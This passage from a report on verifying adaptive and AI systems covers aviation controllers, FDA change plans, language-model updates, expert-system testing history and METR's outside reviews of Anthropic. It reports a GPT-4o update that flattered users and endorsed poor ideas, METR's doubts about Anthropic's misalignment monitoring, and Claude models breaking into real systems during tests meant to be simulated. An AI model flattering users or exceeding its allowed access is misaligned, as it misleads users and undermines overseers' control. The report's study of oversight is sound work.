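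| Simulation | Regulators have no shared benchmark by which to judge a developer's simulator | Common simulations of known accuracy |
| Monitoring | The software in service is no longer quite the software that engineers tested | Tools that measure confidence and stability in flight |
| Certification plan | No earlier approval shows how much evidence is enough | Experience from research programmes, perhaps with a written safety argument |

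Brute-force simulation doesn't close the second gap. Trying five values for each of three parameters takes 125 runs, but doing the same for ten parameters takes almost 10 million. Developers also can't easily get redundancy by writing two different adaptive controllers and comparing them, because both may reach a good result while producing different outputs along the way.

Santhanam thought existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin agrees that a developer could write all the required documents, but points out that the standard provides no way to measure whether they are adequate. This objection is convincing, because a test plan can meet the documentation requirements and still leave most of what the software might learn untested.

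One way around the gaps is to give the software a smaller role. Jacklin gives the example of a Cirrus light aircraft with a button that levels the wings, even from a bank of 75 degrees. Its makers certified the button as part of the autopilot, a tool that the pilot chooses to use, which is easier than certifying a controller that acts by itself.

### The NASA and Honeywell study

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later funded a study by NASA and Honeywell of the same problem. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) examined a controller that learns in the background but uses what it has learned only when the pilot or a fault detector triggers it. They found two basic obstacles to testing it. The learned settings can take infinitely many values, so testing can't cover them all. Testers also can't easily say what the correct output of a test is,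 because it depends on what the software has learned so far.

Their answer was to put more of the work into requirements for the whole system before anyone applies DO-178C to the code. They set five objectives:

- Developers show that the learning is stable and converges.
- Monitors check during flight that this remains true.
- The adaptive part controls the aircraft only when it should.
- Switching it on or off doesn't jolt the aircraft.
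- It doesn't learn from noise, or drift away from a good answer when there is nothing useful to learn.

Wilkinson and colleagues also want designers to keep every learned setting within a verified range and provide a fallback if a setting leaves it. In the earlier roll example, suppose the controls respond after 0.2 seconds. Any fixed $k$ from 4.2 to 5.4 then keeps the aircraft stable, even if the damage makes errors grow twice as fast as before. If errors grow two and a half times as fast, no value of $k$ keeps it stable.

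Bounds like these make verification possible, but they also weaken the case for learning. If every value from 4.2 to 5.4 is safe for all the damage considered, the designers could fix $k$ at 5. Learning can then improve how well the aircraft flies, but it isn't needed to keep the aircraft stable. To handle damage that no fixed setting can handle, the range has to include settings that are safe for one kind of damage and unsafe for another, and the proof must show that the software picks the right one in time.

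Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that developers should rely more on mathematical analysis and less on testing, and that aviation rules needed no major change. The second conclusion is a little optimistic, because two techniques the approach requires did not exist: a way to divide the learned settings into groups that behave alike, and a way to measure how much of the range the engineers have checked. They also left their comparison with DO-178C's objectives unfinished and recommended trying the whole method on a real system.

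### Reinforcement learning on a passenger jet

The most thorough recent flight tests took place in Europe. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that learned to fly a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet, by reinforcement learning during the flight. It started with no model of the aircraft. For about 20 seconds, it moved the controls in a set pattern and estimated how the aircraft responded. It then learned to follow pitch or roll commands.

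Before flying, the team tested the controller in simulation at different speeds and with different learning settings. They also used a search program to look for the combination of errors in the aircraft's assumed weight, balance and aerodynamics that made the controller perform worst. They then retuned the controller for that case and could repeat the search. This is a practical way to test a controller that keeps changing, because it looks for conditions in which the learning goes wrong rather than checking what the controller has learned in a single condition.

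The team ran 36 trials between November 2022 and December 2023 and counted seven as failures, four of them in the first eight trials. In two of those four, the controller's estimates had the wrong sign, so it had in effect learned that the controls worked backwards. In the last campaign, 13 of 15 trials succeeded. Both failures happened when the crew extended the flaps to 40 degrees while the controller was learning, although it handled all three extensions of 15 degrees or less. Between the first two campaigns, the team also changed how the controller learned, so the 36 trials don't give a failure rate for any one version.

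The team judged that the controller met 11 of its 15 specifications. They did not check the other four, which covered turbulence, the quality of the response, handling by a pilot, and tolerance of faults such as engine failure. Fault tolerance is the most important omission, because surviving faults was the purpose of the project. Flaps and landing gear change the airflow much as some damage would, but the crew can always retract them.

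Konatala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the FAA still had not certified any adaptive flight controller. EASA's learning assurance also excluded systems that learn in use. Its 2026 draft covers reinforcement learning, but developers can use reinforcement learning to train a program on the ground and then freeze it, which is much easier to assure than learning in flight.

### Four policies for change

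Regulators and developers have four main ways to deal with a system that changes:

| Policy | What the evidence covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze before release | One version | The world changes and the software doesn't |
| Bound the learning | Everything the software can do within fixed limits | Someone must be able to measure the danger |
| Approve planned changes in advance | The procedure for making and testing new versions | Small losses can add up, and some changes are unforeseen |
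| Re-verify at each update | Each version separately | Cost, and faults that the tests don't look for |

Bounding the learning is the only one of the four approaches that suits a controller that must adapt in seconds. The other three require time for people or test programs to examine a new version before anyone uses it, and most medical software and chatbots allow that time.

### Medical devices

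The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in approving changes in advance. Normally, the maker of a medical device must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI software, this can mean a new application each time its makers improve it by retraining. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

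A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays from two brands of scanner. Its plan might let the maker release a version retrained for a third brand, but only if that version finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fresh set of 500 X-rays and does no worse on the two old brands. Extending the program from adults to children would normally need a new application.

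The FDA's approach is a compromise between the two sides of the dispute. It accepts evidence about the process, but each new version still has to pass tests before release. The guidance also covers updates that the software makes automatically, if the plan describes them. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes don't trigger a new assessment if the provider defined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

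Repeated testing gives harmful updates more chances to pass by luck. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 64%. Performance can also slip gradually. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten approved updates can lower a detection rate from 95% to 85%. The statisticians Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon call this "bio-creep". A good plan should require comparing every update with the original version as well as the latest one, to prevent gradual decline, and using fresh test data, to make lucky passes less likely to recur.

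### Language models

Developers of large language models mostly re-verify at each update, and updates come quickly. Two of the 2026 benchmark studies described earlier tested OpenAI models from different generations, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2. A score can therefore be correct for the model tested but out of date by the time a reader sees it.

A comparison between two versions of a system can exaggerate a change in performance if every test case has the same correct answer. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether 500 numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that had merely become more inclined to answer "no" would get almost all of them wrong. When the researchers added an equal number of non-primes, the drop between versions was from 84% to 51%, which is still serious but much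 smaller.

An update can also pass every test and still be bad. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed poor ideas, and three days later it began to withdraw it. OpenAI said that the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. As with MYCIN, rerunning old cases reveals only the kinds of damage that those cases can show. Adding a test for each new kind of failure can catch it in later updates, but only after it has already affected users.

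Developers who make small updates must also decide when to repeat expensive safety tests. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had used four times as much effective computing power as the last one assessed, or when six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated. The time limit is sensible because many minor changes can add up to a major one.

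Businesses that build on these models have less control. Many suppliers offer dated versions that stay fixed, so a hospital can test one and keep using it. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, and the hospital must move to a new one on the supplier's schedule. It can prepare by keeping a set of cases with answers its doctors have approved, and running the new version on all of them before the supplier retires the old one.

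## Whether the methods were used, and what passed from one generation to the next

A hospital that reruns its own approved cases on every new language model is doing what MYCIN's developers recommended in 1984. Developers have had plenty of good advice since then, but it is harder to find out how many followed it, which methods caught the most faults, and whether researchers who test neural networks learned anything from those who tested expert systems.

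### The NASA and IBM survey

The best evidence about practice comes from a survey that NASA and IBM ran around 1990. In *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert report replies from 70 people on 60 expert-system projects. About 93% of them were developers. Most of the systems diagnosed faults, mainly in aerospace, and 70% were already in operation. The average system took 23 person-months to build, a small effort by NASA's standards.

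Of the systems, 52% had no written requirements. In interviews, some developers said they took "requirements" to mean a formal document that needed approval before work could start, and a few thought such methods would be disastrous for an expert system. Others built a prototype, wrote requirements that described it, and then tested the system against them. This is better than having no requirements, but requirements based on a prototype will include its mistakes unless someone questions them.

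Checking took up 24% of the development effort on average. Of the respondents, 66% used functional tests, 59% had an expert check the knowledge base, and 44% used structural tests, but each method was the only one used on at least one project. The interviews also revealed weaknesses in the structural tests. Many developers wrote cases that they hoped would cover the important rules but never measured whether they did, and apparently nobody tested how rules interacted.

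The problems respondents reported most often were measuring test coverage (63%), validating the knowledge (60%) and the complexity of the task (40%). Only 11% mentioned certification, perhaps because few of their systems needed it. Some respondents weren't sure whether their system was finished, and one answered that "it is just a prototype but we have many users".

The answers about quality are hard to reconcile. Most respondents (79%) had expected their system to be at least as accurate as the human expert, but 62% thought it was less accurate. Yet 96% of those with an opinion considered it at least as reliable as ordinary software. French and colleagues could not tell whether the systems were poor or the expectations too high. Most of the answers were developers' estimates of their own work, and without written requirements it is unclear what standard of accuracy they used. Users were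 more negative than developers, and all of them rated V&V as hard, but only about five users took part.

Kelley and colleagues also examined the V&V requirements for software on the planned space station to see which would work for expert systems. They reduced them to 50 distinct requirements, of which 27 were general enough to apply to any software and another seven could be satisfied by existing processes. The other 16 were unusually difficult or impossible to satisfy, often because they assumed a waterfall project or a detailed specification. By this count, about two-thirds of the requirements were workable for expert systems, which supports the view that many projects declared the classical methods unsuitable without trying them.

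Business developers seem to have relied on even simpler checks. Preece cites a 1991 survey by O'Leary in which inspection was the most common method, and describes inspection as little more than proofreading. O'Keefe and O'Leary, apparently writing about the same survey, name test cases as the dominant method of systematic validation. Both statements can be true if inspection does not count as systematic validation.

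### Five studies of how well the methods worked

In 1998 Preece reviewed the studies that had measured the effectiveness of these methods and knew of only five:

| Study | System | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI, 1990 | About 100 aerospace rules with real faults | Simple rule checker and manual tests | Found real faults, but nobody knew how many there were in total |
| Minnesota, 1992 | 41 rules for making computer chips, with planted faults | Simple rule checker, structural tests and functional tests | Tests found far more than the checker |
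| SAIC, 1993 | Two nuclear-power systems with planted faults | Reading by hand and two rule checkers | Groups with a checker found almost twice as many faults |
| Concordia, 1994 | Four real systems | The rule checker COVER | 10 to 66 anomalies in each system |
| Savoie, 1997 | 207 aerospace rules in three versions, each with different planted faults | Two rule checkers and a test generator | Together found at least 61% of the faults in each version |

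The Minnesota researchers planted faults from different stages of development. Their results were the worst for rule checking:

| Method | Specification faults found | Design faults found | Implementation faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Structural tests | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Functional tests | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Preece gives two reasons to be cautious about these figures. The system was so small that testers could try every input, which is rarely possible in industry. The checker was also very basic and compared only pairs of rules.

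The checkers did better in an experiment by SAIC, an American contractor. Groups of developers and experts searched for the planted faults either unaided or with one of two tools. VERITE was an improved version of COVER, and MetaCheck was a simulation of a better tool that did not yet exist. Groups with VERITE found 59% of the faults and groups with MetaCheck found 69%. The groups with tools took 18% less time than the unaided groups and raised half as many false alarms. The unaided groups must have found only about a third of the faults. That is a poor result for reading rules by hand, which most of the NASA respondents relied on to some extent. But SAIC did not compare the checkers with running test cases.

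Researchers at the University of Savoie in France tried two checkers and a test-case generator. One checker looked for conflicts and redundancy and always found at least 35% of the faults. The other looked for missing rules and, like the test generator, always found at least 27%. Less than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool. Each tool mostly found faults that the others missed, which is the best evidence that developers should combine methods. The three tools together still missed up to 39% of the faults in a version. The test generator's cases exercised at most 46% of the rules, a limit the researchers set to save computing time.

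The Concordia figures need the most care because they count anomalies, which may be harmless. COVER reported 66 anomalies in a British health-planning system, including 40 conflicts, but only ten in NASA's program for the astronauts' backpack, all redundancies. Preece states that COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in all four systems, but the published counts do not separate these faults from harmless anomalies.

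Preece called the evidence sparse because these results are almost impossible to combine. The researchers used different systems, different tools and slightly different kinds of planted fault, and three versions of one program are too few for statistical confidence. Nobody had measured how well formal proofs worked. Preece had an interest in the outcome, having co-authored the Concordia and Savoie studies, and was a developer of COVER, but the review reports the unfavourable Minnesota figures in full.

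Preece wanted a much larger study, in which researchers would build example systems of every important type, agree on a standard version of each method, plant faults modelled on real mistakes, and repeat the experiment until there were enough results to support conclusions. One obstacle was the lack of good data on real mistakes, because developers did not like to publicize their failures. Preece added that ordinary software engineering was hardly in a better position.

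Nobody seems to have run that study for expert systems. VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, comes closer, but it compares verifiers only with one another. An engineer with a month to check a network can't learn from the results whether to spend that time on proofs, more tests or correcting the training labels.

### The rise and decline of a research community

Research on checking expert systems grew quickly in the late 1980s. *Validation of knowledge-based systems*, a report on a 1994 workshop in Amsterdam, notes that most of the major AI conferences had held workshops on the subject for the previous five years. The papers at the 1993 American workshop, *Validation and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, ranged from the logic of specifications to experience using verification tools to maintain rule bases. European researchers had their own symposium, EUROVAV, which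 met every two years from 1991 to 1999.

Organisations with a practical need for the work funded it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the electricity industry's research institute paid SAIC for its experiment and for a study of whether 134 methods from conventional software would work on expert systems. *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece's survey of the North American work up to about 1994, reports that the tools KB-Reducer and COVER had found faults in industrial systems already in use.

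Lockheed's EVA was the most ambitious of the checkers, but by the time of Preece's survey the company had stopped developing it and nobody was using it. One of the main reasons was that its developers had written it in Prolog, which made it hard to move to other computers. Several groups had adapted proof methods from conventional software, but all except IBM had tried them only on toy systems. IBM successfully applied its "Cleanroom" method, a disciplined process of specification, review and statistical testing, to a system of industrial size.

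In *Validation Of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a reassessment of the subject, Batarseh and Gonzalez (2015) write that the field had become less important over the previous decade and that research had "reduced drastically". They name persistent software problems and failures as one of the main reasons for the decline. They also argue that only rigorous V&V can eliminate such failures, and that the industry still lacked rigorous methods.

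This explanation is incomplete at best. Failures normally make buyers want more checking, so they are an odd reason for researchers to have done less of it. The failures may have discouraged people from building expert systems, which would have left less to check.

A change in the systems probably mattered as much. Preece had already noticed in the mid-1990s that developers were building fewer stand-alone expert systems and were combining rules with databases, conventional code and sometimes neural networks. A program that checks only rules can verify little of a system in which rules are one part among many. Preece reported that researchers were beginning to study these mixed systems, but the established tools were of little use for them.

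A few people kept working on validation methods. Batarseh, Gonzalez and Knauf (2010), in *Validation Of Knowledge-Based Systems Through Commonkads*, proposed drawing test cases from the documents of CommonKADS, a standard method for developing knowledge-based systems, then reducing their number to save effort. Gonzalez and Knauf had been working on ways to reduce test sets since the 1990s.

### What passed to the study of neural networks

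In *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey of AI for the US military, Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote that there was "limited work" on verifying and validating expert systems, for which they cited one reference, and "very little current research" on applying such techniques to neural networks.

Neither statement describes the field well. Researchers had spent over a decade verifying and validating expert systems. By 2019, Reluplex and DeepXplore were two years old, and Borg and colleagues had collected 64 papers on verifying and validating learned components. The remark more likely reflects that knowledgeable people had overlooked the earlier work than that little of it existed.

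Reference lists are further evidence of this. The papers on Reluplex and DeepXplore seem to cite no work on checking rule bases. Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage with line coverage in ordinary code, although Rushby's proposal to count the rules that fired during testing was closer to what they were doing. Two papers can't represent a whole literature, but many later researchers started from these two.

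A few people worked on both kinds of system. Tim Menzies presented a paper at the 1994 workshop in Amsterdam, and by 2002 was working on monitors for software that learns in use. In 2024 Rushby and Robin Bloomfield argued that engineers can't understand neural networks well enough to rely on them in critical systems, and should guard them with simpler components. Rushby had asked in 1988 how badly an expert system could fail, so in this case the idea clearly passed from one generation to the next. The idea also had an independent origin in the Simplex architecture, which came from control engineering.

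Medicine has kept the same kind of test the longest. In the 2024 preprint of their comparison of OpenAI's o1 with physicians, Brodeur and colleagues credit a 1959 paper by Ledley and Lusted with making difficult diagnostic cases the standard test of medical expert systems. Physicians have discussed such cases in journals throughout this period, so researchers could use them to test each new kind of program.

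Most of the other similarities have simpler explanations:

| Idea | With expert systems | With learned components | Likely connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical cases as a test | MYCIN's evaluations | Comparisons of language models with physicians | Inherited through medicine |
| Limiting the worst failure | Minimum competency | Guards and run-time monitors | Partly inherited, partly from control engineering |
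| Structural coverage | Counting rules that fire | Counting active neurons | Found again, both times by analogy with ordinary code |
| Small changes to test inputs | Rushby's altered test cases | Searches for adversarial examples | Found again by machine-learning researchers |
| Rerunning old cases after a change | MYCIN's case library | Tests of each new model version | Both taken from ordinary software testing |

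Rediscovering an idea can waste effort. Proponents of neuron coverage might have learned from Rushby's 1988 report that it would miss combinations of neurons, as rule coverage misses combinations of rules. They could also have learned this from testers of ordinary programs, who had long known that covering each part separately is a poor test of how the parts work together.

There was also less to pass on than one might assume. The most developed methods for expert systems compared named conditions in explicit rules, and a neural network has neither. These methods could become useful again where engineers return to rules, as some applicants to the European aviation regulator have done.

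### Independent assessment, then and now

Checking by outsiders has a more continuous history. One naval laboratory wrote the Trident submarines' software and another checked it. Both were working for the navy, which would have to rely on the result. The navy could see all the evidence and decide what to do about a fault.

Outsiders occasionally checked expert systems too. Rushby and Crow, of the research institute SRI, examined NASA's program for the astronauts' backpack. They could study the complete rule base and publish blunt conclusions about it. The NASA and IBM advisers in mission control also had good access, but they could not enforce their advice.

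In 2026 the best-documented outside assessor of an AI company was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. It had been reviewing documents for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, since at least 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage work. METR was therefore judging Anthropic's argument that the risk was low, which is harder than comparing a program with a written specification.

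#### The October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

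Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in its safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. A company that wanted only a favourable verdict would have had good reason to use its veto on this review.

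#### Deeper access and more redactions

The terms changed that same month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company supplied their equipment and workspace, and could still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

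The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about fifteen interviews and took about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks. That is roughly half a person-year. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

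METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although it would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that important evidence is missing.

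METR lost more of its evidence after Anthropic gave up its veto than before, probably because the October reviewers had seen only a risk report, while the later team had also seen internal data on training and computing power. Deeper access gives assessors better evidence, but more of it is secret.

#### The case for and against the arrangement

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outsiders see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. It wants these evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. Without outside review, the public would have to rely entirely on Anthropic's own account.

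Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems that earlier checks missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering material for METR then noticed transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company went on to search about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

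SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with the kind of ties found in this community could be barred from auditing a client. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are backed by the government.

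Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms, and the loss of the veto answers part of the complaint. METR's published disagreements are also evidence against the idea that it simply approves whatever the company does. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The objection about authority is stronger. METR can publish a warning, but it can't delay a release or require a repair, and Anthropic can decide not to invite it back.

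Outsiders also can't repeat METR's work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that access, expertise and repeatable tests all matter. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it would not give the committee the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

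The Trident software was hardly open to the public either, but the navy, which depended on it, could read the whole assessment and refuse to use the software. People who depend on Anthropic's models can read only the redacted version, and the company decides what to do next. An assessor chosen by a regulator and required to report to that regulator in full would be much closer to the Trident arrangement, and could still keep commercial secrets from competitors.
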